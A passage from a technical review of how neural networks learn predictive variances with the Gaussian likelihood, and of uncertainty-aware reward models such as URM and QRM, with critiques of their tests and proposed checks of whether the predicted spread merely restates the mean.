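The second term can even make quiet data look noisier than noisy data, as an example from Sluijterman and colleagues shows. One group of 100 points has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model must use a single mean for both groups but can give each its own variance. The loss then has two local minima, one with the mean near 2 and one near 5. At the minimum near 2, the fitted standard deviations are about 0.5 for the first group and 2.9 for the second, so the quieter group appears almost six times as noisy.

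Seitzer and colleagues found a less artificial example in a simulated task called ObjectSlide, where the network predicts how an object will move after a robot acts. The network trained with the Gaussian NLL fitted the easy cases very accurately and assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data. That fraction contained the cases that mattered most, those with nontrivial physical interactions.

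In a reward model, a large σ of this kind would look like disagreement among raters even where they agree completely. It could still help flag wrong scores on familiar kinds of response, but training the mean properly would be better.

The loss does not always make the mean less accurate. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper, networks trained with it predicted more accurately than networks trained with squared error. Down-weighting points is right when they are noisy, but early in training σ² mostly reflects what the network has not learned yet.

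### Weakening the division by σ²

The oldest remedy is a warm-up, which Nix and Weigend recommended when they introduced these networks in 1994. Developers hold the variance constant while the network learns the mean, then train both. Sluijterman and colleagues found that a warm-up fixed the network's fit to the sine wave. A stronger penalty on large weights in the part of the network that predicts the variance also fixed it, even without a warm-up. That penalty is awkward to apply in many modern networks, because the variance is one more output of a shared network.

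Seitzer and colleagues instead changed the loss. Their β-NLL multiplies each point's loss by a power of its own variance:

β-NLL = stop(σ^(2β)) × [½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)].

The "stop" marks a stop-gradient, so training treats the factor as a fixed number. This is essential because, with β = 1 and no stop-gradient, the loss would simplify to ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − μ)². That loss is lowest at σ² = 0.37 whatever the error is, so the variance would carry no information.

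The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2 − 2β). At β = 0 this is the gradient of the ordinary Gaussian NLL, and at β = 1 the division disappears, leaving the gradient of squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, which divides the error by σ instead of σ². In the two-point example, this makes the pulls at A and B both 1.

With β = 0.5 the network learned the sine wave without trouble. On ObjectSlide the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as with squared error (0.0068). But on 12 standard regression datasets, squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12, compared with nine for β = 1, seven for β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary Gaussian NLL. Setting β = 1 gives the mean output the same gradient as squared error, but the variance output's gradient still affects the layers that the two share.

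β-NLL also can't tell a noisy point from a difficult one. It changes how hard training works on points with a large σ², and σ² still absorbs whatever error is left. Seitzer and colleagues say that the right weighting depends on the task. If the large variances come from real noise, a higher β spends the network's capacity on points that it cannot predict anyway.

### Shielding the mean from the variance

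Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a model faithful if its mean is no less accurate than that of the same network trained without a variance output. Two changes to training guarantee this. The first multiplies the gradient for the mean by σ², which cancels the likelihood's division by σ². The second stops the variance output's gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The mean then gets the same updates as under squared error, so with the same random seed the two models predict the same means throughout training.

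The test data were 498 closely spaced points and two isolated points on a curve. Ordinary Gaussian NLL training missed one of the isolated points badly and accounted for the error by predicting a large variance there. Using β = 0.5 reduced the problem but did not remove it, while β = 1 and the faithful method fitted both points.

The damage on real data was sometimes severe. On a dataset about ship engines, with targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the typical error was 0.025 after training with squared error, 0.533 with the Gaussian NLL and 0.159 with β = 0.5. The faithful method matched squared error on all 11 datasets, as the theorem requires. Among the methods that did not harm the mean, it had the best-calibrated variances, or tied for the best, on eight of the datasets.

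A faithful variance still includes the error in the predicted mean. Stirn and colleagues showed this with networks that compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. The images had no added noise, yet the learned variance was high along the edges of the digits, where compression loses detail. They then added noise to a known patch of each image, trained a second model, and subtracted the first model's variance from the second's. The patch reappeared in the difference because the compression error was in both variances and cancelled out.

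### Networks large enough to memorise the data

So far the problem has been a mean that underfits, but large networks can also overfit. If a network has enough capacity to pass through every training point, including the noise, the training errors go to zero and so does σ². When the error is exactly zero, the loss is just ½ log σ², which falls without limit as σ² approaches zero.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped both kinds of failure. They used one network for the mean and another for the precision (1/σ²), and penalised large weights in each:

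ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × [γ × (penalty on the mean network) + (1 − γ) × (penalty on the precision network)].

Here ρ sets how much the data count relative to the penalties, and γ divides the penalties between the two networks. Training many models across the range of both settings produced what the paper calls a phase diagram, with five regions:

| Penalties | Learned mean | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|
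| Very strong on both networks | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean | Flat | Absorbs the whole pattern in the data |
| Weak overall, or weak on the mean | Passes through the training points | Shrinks towards zero |
| Moderate on the mean, weak on the variance | Reasonable | Matches each training error exactly |
| Balanced | Reasonable | Reasonable |

When the penalties are weak overall, a small change in γ can switch the model abruptly from predicting a flat mean to memorising the training data. A theory that replaces the networks with arbitrary smooth functions gave much the same map of regions, as did experiments on several datasets. This agreement suggests that the regions do not depend on a particular architecture. The theory also indicates that the line ρ = 1 − γ should always cross the balanced region, so developers can search along that line instead of over a whole grid.

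Models chosen this way usually beat β-NLL, often by a huge margin. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, their mean squared error was 0.11, against 15 for β-NLL. These comparisons need some caution because the β-NLL results varied enormously between runs, and other papers report no errors this large on the same data. On house prices, the chosen model did worse than always predicting the average, with a squared error of 1.22 against about 1 on data scaled to a variance of 1.

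### Fitting the variance afterwards

The most recent large comparison, *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), identifies three problems with training a mean and a variance together: variance overfitting, optimisation trouble of the kind that Seitzer and colleagues found, and features that suit the mean but not the variance. Its remedy is to train an ordinary network on squared error, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. The network's errors on that data are realistic, so the variance doesn't shrink to zero. The method attaches a simple linear variance output to each of several layers and combines the resulting predictions.

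They tested the method on 13 prediction targets. Ten were properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset, with 110,000 molecules for training and 10,000 held out. The other three were the ages of people in photographs, house prices, and the release years of songs. To make the comparison fair, they multiplied each competing method's variances by one constant, chosen using the same held-out data. The table gives results for a molecular energy called U₀ and for age. Lower values are better throughout.

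| Method | U₀: average error | U₀: NLL | Age: average error | Age: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, constant variance | 5.64 | −2.85 | 4.88 | 3.43 |
| Gaussian NLL | 5.89 | −2.93 | 4.86 | 3.37 |
| β-NLL | 5.48 | −2.86 | 4.87 | 3.32 |
| Faithful | 5.62 | −2.32 | 4.88 | 3.60 |
| Fitted afterwards | 5.64 | −3.46 | 4.88 | 3.25 |

The Gaussian NLL model severely overfit its variances. Before rescaling, it scored 28.5 on U₀ and 27.4 on age because its variances were far too small for new data. Rescaling the variances by a single constant fixed most of this. Although they were on the wrong scale, they often still ranked the predictions correctly by reliability.

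The optimisation trouble hardly appeared. Average errors were similar across methods, and on some targets the plain Gaussian NLL had the lower error. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the NLL on validation data was lowest, which can happen before the predicted mean is accurate. That may explain some of the earlier results, but it can't explain the sine wave result, where the error stayed high for 10 million updates. More likely, the loop is a real risk whose severity depends on the network and the data. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better on the sine wave.

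The post-hoc method had the best NLL on most targets, though β-NLL clearly beat it on house prices (0.43 against 0.52). On one of the energy targets, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to outperform the jointly trained models. It also worked on two large pretrained chemistry models, UMA and AllScAIP, which would have been too expensive to retrain. For UMA, the NLL improved from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36. This makes the method attractive for reward models, which are also expensive to retrain, but it needs held-out ratings. Because the frozen mean has some error on held-out data, the fitted variance includes that error as well as the noise.

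### Do features trained for the mean still hold the variance?

The faithful method did worse on U₀ than a constant variance, even after rescaling. On some targets, its most certain predictions had larger errors than the rest. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the cause is the features, the internal representation that the output layers read. In the faithful method, only training the mean changes the shared layers, so nothing in training leads them to keep information relevant only to the noise.

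The illustration has two inputs. The first determines the average of y, and the second determines how widely y varies. A network trained to predict the average can discard the second input completely. A variance output added on top of that network could then not recover the noise level, no matter how much data it had. In a reward model, the first input might be how accurate an answer is, and the second might be whether it takes a side on a divisive question.

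Research on neural regression collapse suggests that networks do discard such information. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six tasks with squared error and examined the features in the last layer. When a network predicts a single number, these features collapse towards a line, although they could vary in hundreds of directions. The line points along the weights that produce the prediction. Weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks a network's weights, causes this collapse. The features did not collapse without it, and a small amount was enough to make them do so.

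Complete collapse would make the variance restate the mean exactly. The following derivation is original, but it takes only a few lines. Let h be the features, w the weights for the mean and v the weights for the variance, so that

μ = w·h + b and log σ² = v·h + c.

If the features lie on a line along w, then h = t × w for some number t, which is the only thing that differs between responses. Solving the first equation for t and substituting it into the second gives

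log σ² = c + k(μ − b), where k = (v·w) / (w·w).

The log variance is a linear function of the mean. If k is 0.5, each extra point of reward multiplies σ² by 1.65, whatever the response contains. A more flexible variance output would not help, because any function of h is a function of t and therefore of μ. It could at best learn the average spread of ratings at each level of reward.

Real networks collapse only approximately, so the last layer may keep some of the information needed to predict variance. To test how much, Jordahn and colleagues fitted variance outputs to different layers of networks trained only for the mean. For all 13 targets, a linear output did worse on the last layer than on the best intermediate layer. With well-chosen weight decay, a small neural network on the last layer closed this gap completely on ten targets and partly on U₀. In most cases, the last layer still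 contained the information, but in a form that a linear output could not use.

The gap remained for one other molecular property and for age. Andriopoulos and colleagues had also found collapse in a similar network trained to predict age from the same collection of photographs. The two results are consistent, although neither paper measured both collapse and variance in the same model. Using an earlier layer may not always be enough either, because Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found that collapse extends several layers below the output, including in a network trained to predict age.

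None of these experiments used a language model, and there are reasons to expect less collapse in one. Most language models are transformers, and the transformers that Jordahn and colleagues tested lost little at the last layer. On house prices, a linear output on the last layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.51 for the best single layer, and in AllScAIP every layer did about equally well. Collapse may also be a symptom of poor training, since *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that it tends to occur alongside high test error. But a reward model normally has a linear output on its last layer, the arrangement most exposed to the problem.

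Developers therefore have to choose whether to let the variance output's gradient reach the shared layers. If they do, those layers may retain the information needed to predict the variance, but a large variance can also stop the mean from learning. Blocking the gradient protects the mean but makes it more likely that σ ends up restating μ.

### Which failures couple σ to μ

Of these failures, only collapsed features make σ a function of μ. The coupling is spurious because it would appear even if the noise were unrelated to the reward. In a regression of log σ on μ, it would appear as a nearly straight line with little scatter. To test whether an intermediate layer holds more information, researchers can fit a second variance output to that layer and check whether it predicts disagreement between raters better than σ does, after controlling for μ.

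When a network fails to learn the mean for part of the data, its variance there is wrong, but σ is at most loosely tied to μ. On the sine wave, a prediction of 0 can come with a σ of 0.01, where the fitted curve crosses zero, or with a σ of about 0.28, where the network predicts a flat line. So μ does not determine σ. In a reward model, however, the responses that the network has not learned to score would tend to get a reward near the average. Suppose it gives every legal answer a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the raters agree that some deserve a 0 and others a 4. Those answers would all have a large σ, and a plot of σ against μ would show a hump around 2. The residuals from that curve would help to predict errors in the score but would not measure disagreement among raters. Training the same network on squared error can test for this problem. If its predictions are much better where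 σ was large, the large σ came from failing to fit a mean that the network could have learned.

Variance overfitting mainly puts σ on the wrong scale, which a larger λ in the penalty can correct. When the variance network memorises individual training errors, σ is close to random on new responses, but neither this nor the scale error ties σ to μ.

The coupling between mean and variance can also be a real feature of the data. Stirn and colleagues trained their model on laboratory measurements of how well different guide molecules direct a gene-silencing tool, with several repeats for each guide. The more effective guides also had noisier measurements, so a correct variance would rise with the mean. They separated this noise from the model's error by training once on the individual repeats and once on their averages, then subtracting, as they had with the images.

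Researchers could do the same with ratings from several people. Averaging four ratings per response leaves a quarter of the variance, so the subtraction would recover about three quarters of the real disagreement if the two models make similar errors. If the recovered part still varies with μ, the coupling comes at least partly from the raters. Researchers cannot run this check on data that record only which of two responses won.

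## A reward model trained on human ratings

A network trained on ratings can learn a variance that carries information beyond the mean. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) used ratings to train URM, a Gaussian reward model that predicts five attributes of a response. Their tests suggest that URM's variance flags unreliable scores, but none rules out that σ was following μ or the margin. They also trained the released version using a different loss, which pushes σ towards zero.

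### How URM produces a reward and a variance

URM starts from Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A new output layer takes the internal representation at the end of the response and returns a mean and a log standard deviation for each of five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Lou and colleagues trained this layer and the network beneath it on HelpSteer2, which has about 21,000 responses rated from 0 to 4. The loss was the Gaussian NLL, summed over the five attributes.

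They then froze the model and used preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss to train a gating layer, a small network that gives each attribute a weight. The final reward is the weighted sum of the five means.

The uncertainty estimate ignores these weights and simply adds the five variances, so it is not the variance of the reward. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1, while verbosity has a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 1. If the two vary independently, the variance of the reward is 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.09, but the plain sum is 1.1. Nearly all of that sum comes from verbosity, which barely affects the reward. The sum also probably counts some disagreement twice, because *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness ratings across the dataset.

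### Two losses that cannot teach a variance

Lou and colleagues considered drawing a random reward from each response's distribution and applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the draws, but rejected this because they derived a gradient of exactly zero for σ. The derivation is wrong, although the loss is still unsuitable. Random variation in the margin raises the Bradley-Terry loss on average. For example, a constant margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, while margins of 0 and 2 with equal probability give an average loss of 0.41. Training would therefore shrink σ on every pair, whichever response the annotator chose.

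Their other loss, attribute regression, also draws a random reward, but compares it with the rating by squared error. Averaged over the draws, the loss for a rating R is

(R − μ)² + σ².

The rating appears only in the first term, so every example pushes σ towards zero, however much raters disagree. In practice, σ fell to about 0.01. The Gaussian NLL version kept variances at a reasonable size, and Lou and colleagues used it for their uncertainty tests.

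The regression version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 for Skywork-Reward. Neither the Gaussian NLL version nor a version without a variance output improved on Skywork-Reward. The comparison with the Gaussian NLL version is uneven, because Lou and colleagues averaged the weights of two regression models but did not do this for the Gaussian NLL version. A σ of 0.01 can't have improved the accuracy by representing disagreement. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws made training more robust.

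### The ratings behind the variance

At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Wang, Dong and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped a prompt if the gap was still more than 2 points for either of its responses. These and other quality checks excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data.

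This is sensible if most disagreement comes from carelessness, but it leaves little variance to learn. Three ratings within 2 points of each other have a variance of at most 0.89, whereas ratings of 0, 0 and 4 have a variance of 3.56. URM's loss also uses a single score per attribute for each response, so the network gets no information about how far the three raters differed. It can only learn how much scores vary across similar-looking responses, which includes real differences in quality that the predicted mean doesn't capture.

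### What the tests of σ show

Lou and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs using three multiplication problems, such as 21343 × 39414, each answered with only a number. They compared these with three consistently rated conversations from the training data. The predicted variance was much larger for the multiplication problems. All three answers are correct, so competent raters would have agreed about them, and the large variance was not a sign of disagreement.

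The higher σ on the arithmetic may reflect unfamiliarity, but the arithmetic also differs from the conversations in length and format, and the conversations came from responses that raters agreed about. Another possible explanation is that the model gave the arithmetic middling rewards and σ is largest for such rewards. Six examples are too few to check this by comparing responses with equal μ.

The ensemble version, URME, consists of three URMs trained with different random seeds. Lou and colleagues measured its uncertainty by the largest gap between two members' rewards and by the largest variance any member predicted. Both measures were higher on the arithmetic, with the same limitations.

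They also tested whether preferences were more likely to be correct when uncertainty was low. Using 2,000 prompts from held-out preference data, they discarded responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, and accuracy on the remaining pairs improved. They plot the improvement but give no numbers.

A σ that restates μ could produce the same result. Suppose σ² = μ(4 − μ)/4, which is largest in the middle of the scale. Keeping only responses with σ² below 0.5 leaves those with μ below 0.59 or above 3.41. Any remaining pair with one response from each end has a margin of at least 2.8, and a reasonable reward model will rarely get such a pair wrong. The natural control is to discard the same number of pairs by smallest margin and compare the accuracies. Lou and colleagues did not run this control or compare pairs with similar margins.

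The best-of-N results for URM and URME don't test σ, because URM selected answers by its reward alone and URME by the average reward of its members. The language model Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 805 questions, and GPT-4 compared the selected answers with reference answers. Going from one sample per question to 64 raised the win rate from 81.2% to 85.3% with URM and to 86.4% with URME.

### The released model has a different σ

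The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes training by attribute regression, so people who download the model get the σ that shrinks towards zero rather than the one from the uncertainty tests. The page shows about 62,000 downloads in a month. In its example, a correct answer scores 12.4 and an incorrect one 2.3, so subtracting a σ of about 0.01 would make no practical difference.

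In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured the released model's σ as part of a study of language bias. They scored the same rejected benchmark responses in 23 languages. The rank correlation between σ and the reward was 0.58 across individual responses and 0.43 across language averages. They interpret this as evidence that models give higher scores when they are less certain.

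The loss suggests that the coupling is spurious. On average, the ratings have no direct effect on the gradient for σ, so differences in σ between responses must come from the network's starting weights and the features it learned for the mean. A correlation of 0.58 still leaves much of σ unexplained, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the remainder predicts anything.

Their second measure of uncertainty, the spread across the five attribute means, contains no learned variance. It had a correlation of 0.92 with the reward. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness vary much more than complexity and verbosity, which average about 2. A response that scores 4 rather than 2 on helpfulness and correctness will therefore usually have a wider spread as well as a higher reward.

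### A bounded scale ties σ to μ

Coupling can also be correct, because the ends of a rating scale limit the variance. For any rating r on a scale from 1 to 5, (5 − r)(r − 1) is zero or more. Averaging over raters and rearranging gives

σ² ≤ (5 − μ)(μ − 1).

For a given average rating, the variance is highest when every rating is a 1 or a 5. If raters must use whole numbers, the average also limits how low the variance can be, because an average of 4.5, for example, requires some raters to differ.

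| Average rating | Lowest possible variance | Highest possible variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4 puts the same limits on the spread of ratings, with every average lowered by 1. An accurate σ will therefore tend to fall as μ approaches the top of the scale, but the released URM's σ rises with the reward. This alone doesn't prove that its σ is wrong, because the maximum possible spread also rises with μ among poor responses.

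A σ that follows this pattern can fit the data and still be useless for choosing among the best responses. Best-of-N mostly chooses between high-scoring responses with similar means, such as two that both average 4.8. Suppose 80% of raters give the first a 5 and 20% give it a 4, while 95% give the second a 5 and 5% give it a 1, perhaps because it contains advice that is dangerous for a few people. The variances are 0.16 and 0.76, but a σ that depends only on μ is the same for both, even if it correlates well with the raters' variance across the whole dataset.

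### Comparing σ with the raters at equal μ

To test for this, researchers need several new ratings per response. They can group responses by predicted μ, split each group into a high-σ half and a low-σ half, and compare the raters' average variance in the two halves. If, for responses with μ near 4.8, the variance averages 0.5 in the high-σ half and 0.2 in the low-σ half, σ adds information about disagreement. If both halves average 0.35, σ adds none for those responses, regardless of the correlation over the whole scale.

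Averaging is necessary because a variance estimated from three ratings is very noisy. If the ratings are roughly normal, the estimate's typical error is as large as the true variance. Averaging over the 200 responses in each half reduces this error to about 7%.

Narrow groups matter most near the top of the scale, where the ceiling on variance falls from 1.11 at μ = 4.7 to 0.39 at μ = 4.9. Dividing both the predicted and the observed variance by the ceiling at each response's μ removes much of this trend.

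Researchers should check whether the predicted variances match the observed ones in size as well as in rank order. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and observed variance on three datasets, but the predictions clustered in the middle and barely separated moderate from high disagreement. The ratings also need more than two levels, because the average of yes-or-no labels determines their variance. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) correlates predicted variance with human variance on such labels, so a high correlation there can come entirely from predicting the average well.

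### Predicting quantiles instead of a variance

A mean and a variance can also describe the ratings badly. If nine raters in ten give a 5 and one gives a 1, the mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2. In a normal distribution with these values, the 5% quantile (the value that 5% of ratings fall below) is 2.6 and the 95% quantile is 6.6, which is off the scale. The corresponding quantiles of the actual ratings are 1 and 5.

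Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts the quantiles directly instead of assuming a normal distribution. The loss for the 5% quantile is 0.05 times the gap when a rating is above the prediction and 0.95 times the gap when it is below. The average loss is lowest when 5% of ratings lie below the prediction. Dorka's model, QRM, predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes. Each prediction comes from its own linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model.

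A gating network then gives each attribute a weight, and QRM takes the weighted sum of the attributes' 5% quantiles, then of their 10% quantiles, and so on. This can hide a conflict between attributes. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, equal weights put every quantile of the reward at 0.5, with no spread. A mixture of the attribute distributions, which is how Dorka describes the result, would instead put half the probability on 0 and half on 1.

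The training data limit QRM in the same way as URM. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work, and GPT-4 produced the ratings for the five of the 19 attributes that come from UltraFeedback. QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting labels better, but the benchmark uses only the mean of QRM's distribution.

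Dorka also used the quantiles to train two policies with reinforcement learning. The first maximised the expected reward. The second maximised the average of −exp(−λr) over the predicted rewards r, which gives low rewards more influence. For a single prompt, this average ranks responses in the same order as the pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derived, with β = 1/λ. After training, the second policy had higher quantiles from 5% to 25% than the first, and a similar expected reward.

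If QRM's low quantiles were a linear function of its mean, two policies with the same average mean would also have the same average low quantiles, so the result is evidence against a linear restatement. A nonlinear restatement could still explain it, because the exponential is higher on average for consistent rewards even when the model predicts no spread. For example, its average is higher for two responses that certainly score 1 than for one that certainly scores 0 and another that certainly scores 2. Training a third policy on −exp(−λμ), where μ is the predicted mean, would have controlled for this. The experiment also does not show that people would have found fewer very bad responses, because QRM graded both policies.

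### Later checks of URM and QRM

Later work has mostly checked accuracy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores on newer benchmarks of 66.1 for URM and 64.1 for an 8-billion-parameter QRM, compared with 64.8 for a version of Skywork-Reward and 62.3 for ArmoRM. Wang, He and colleagues also point out that URM's normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent raters who split into two groups, and that QRM's quantiles can cross, with the 20% quantile above the 25% one.

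Their own model generates samples of the reward, whose mean and standard deviation give μ and σ. Ranking responses by μ − 0.4σ instead of μ improved best-of-N results in all nine settings, by at most 0.38 percentage points. They compared these samples, but not the outputs of URM or QRM, with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. *RewardUQ* uses preference pairs to evaluate bounds on epistemic uncertainty, which does not test the spread among raters. None of these papers compares URM's σ or QRM's quantiles with the raters' spread for responses with the same μ, although the repeated HelpSteer2 ratings would make that possible.

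## A Gaussian reward model trained on split votes

Most preference datasets contain no ratings. But when several people choose between the same two responses, their votes show how divided they were, and a Gaussian reward model might learn a variance from those votes. Fang and colleagues trained such models and found that σ stayed strongly correlated with μ. Adding two extra labels per response weakened the correlation. On real data, however, those labels came from a single AI judge, so σ may describe how predictable that judge is rather than how much people disagree.

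### From votes to a mean and a variance

Each model starts from a Llama 3 model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues removed the layer that predicts words and added two linear outputs, which read the same internal representation. One gives the reward mean. The other gives the variance after passing through the softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ), which keeps it positive.

Training uses the pairwise Gaussian likelihood, but the label for a pair is the share of votes for each response instead of a win or loss. A tie counts as half a vote for each response. If two thirds of annotators prefer response 1, the loss is lowest at Φ(z) = 0.67, or z = 0.43.

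Three of the four datasets contain human votes: MultiPref (about 8,000 pairs), HelpSteer2 (9,000) and HelpSteer3 (20,000). In the fourth, PersonalLLM (40,000), the voters are ten reward models, each of which votes for the response it scores higher, so a split vote there doesn't directly measure disagreement among people. Fang and colleagues also dropped the most contested pairs, those with an exactly even vote. The remaining labels can be coarse. With three annotators and no ties, the winner's share is either 0.67 or 1.

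They compared this Gaussian model with two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on the vote shares and one on the majority choice. The model trained on vote shares gave smaller margins, as expected. The Gaussian model could have represented split votes with a larger σ instead of a smaller margin, but its σ and μ were strongly correlated. The paper plots the Pearson correlations but doesn't give their values. The variance output didn't make the model more accurate. After training on HelpSteer3 with the 3-billion-parameter backbone, the Gaussian model scored 78.7% on RewardBench and the Bradley-Terry model 79.4%.

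### The proven ambiguity does not explain the correlation

Fang and colleagues connect this result to their proposition that comparisons leave the scale undetermined. Multiplying every μ and every σ by a positive constant c leaves every preference probability unchanged, as does adding a constant b to every μ.

This ambiguity exists, but it can't produce a correlation, because Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the units of either variable. The correlation between height and weight, for example, is the same in inches and pounds as in centimetres and kilograms. If the correct μ and σ are uncorrelated, then so are cμ + b and cσ, for every b and every positive c.

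However, the proposition understates the freedom because it applies the same b and c to all prompts. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt x can have its own shift b(x) and scale c(x). Parts of this point appear elsewhere, but its application to the correlation between μ and σ is original. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that a separate shift for each prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores, can make differences between prompts account for almost any share of the variation in reward. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about scale for a model with one noise level per prompt.

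Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with the same rewards and the same σ. Then multiply everything for prompt B by 3:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt B, multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward means | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 9 |
| σ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Chance that the better response wins | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Before the change, σ is constant, so it can't vary with μ. Afterwards, the correlation between μ and σ across the four responses is 0.67, although every preference probability is the same as before. Adding a constant to prompt B's rewards can then change the correlation to almost any other value. Subtracting 4 brings it to 0, and subtracting 10 brings it to −0.80. Centring the rewards on zero within each prompt makes them −1 and 1 for prompt A and −3 and 3 for prompt B. The correlation is again 0, even though σ equals the absolute value of μ.

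So comparisons do not determine the pooled correlation, and a strong one may be an accident of the scales that training produced. Training does not set a scale for each prompt separately, but the prompt is part of the network's input, so the scale can easily be larger for coding questions than for small talk.

The same freedom makes σ less reliable as a warning. Someone who ranks responses from many prompts by σ and sends the top 5% to human reviewers would pick prompt B's responses over prompt A's, even though the votes are equally divided on both.

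### A test within each prompt

The shared representation could also explain the correlation. The model has two linear outputs on its last layer, so σ becomes a function of μ if the features collapse. Collapse would tie σ to μ even among responses to the same prompt, whereas b(x) and c(x) do not affect the correlation within a prompt. Comparing the pooled correlation with the correlation within each prompt would therefore help separate the two explanations.

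HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, too few for this test. But the test needs no human labels, so researchers can sample a few dozen new responses to each prompt and run the trained model on them. If σ and μ are strongly correlated in the pooled data but not within prompts, the cause is probably the free scale. If σ also follows μ within prompts, the free scale can't be the whole explanation. Fang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

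### Which of the two responses is contested?

With only two responses per prompt, the votes leave more undetermined than a shift and a scale, because the variances enter the loss only through their sum. That sum is 2 whether σ is 1 for both responses or 1.4 for one and 0.2 for the other. In the example of the blunt message to a relative, if annotators split evenly between a blunt answer and a bland one, we can't tell from the vote which answer divides people.

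Comparisons with other responses to the same prompt can help. A prompt with n responses has n means and n values of σ, but the shift and scale are arbitrary, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one preference probability, so three responses give three probabilities for four unknowns, and four responses give six for six. Determining the means and σ values within a prompt, up to shift and scale, therefore requires at least four responses, all compared with each other. PersonalLLM has about eight responses per prompt, which is enough by this count if the sampled pairs cover them. For HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the model has to rely on similarities between prompts. For example, it could learn that blunt answers tend to produce split votes whatever they are compared with.

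The count also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which is unlikely when the same people judge them. Some annotators like everything and others like nothing, which spreads out every response's rewards without changing any votes. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that if rewards can be correlated, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities whenever there are three or more responses.

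### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add information about single responses. They set a low quality threshold τ₁ and a high one τ₂, and give each response two yes-or-no "anchor" labels, which record whether its quality passes each threshold. Under the Gaussian model, the chance of passing threshold k is

qₖ = Φ((μ − τₖ) / σ).

Write zₖ for Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the normal score that corresponds to this chance. The two chances then give two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

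σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

For example, set the thresholds at −1 and 1. If a response passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so σ = 1 and μ = 0. If the figures are 69% and 31%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so σ = 2 and μ is still 0. With only the low threshold, a lower μ could also explain the drop from 84% to 69%. The thresholds must be far enough apart that the labels aren't nearly redundant, but not so extreme that almost every response gets the same label.

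The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so they also remove the separate shifts and scales. The anchor labels alone determine μ and σ, though the comparisons can make the estimates more precise.

Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true functions as the data grow. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, α measures how smooth the true functions are, and d is the number of features. Language models have thousands of features. With α = 2 and only 1,000 features, halving the bound would take 2⁵⁰² times as much data. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but not how well it works on a few thousand pairs.

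The simulation in which only the anchored model recovered the true σ gives better evidence. Each prompt and response is a list of ten random numbers, and fixed formulas determine each response's true mean and a true σ between 0.01 and 3. Fang and colleagues used 10,000 training examples and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Accuracy improved steadily with more anchor labels, and the anchored model still clearly outperformed the plain Gaussian one after they randomly changed 40% of those labels.

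### Accuracy with anchor labels

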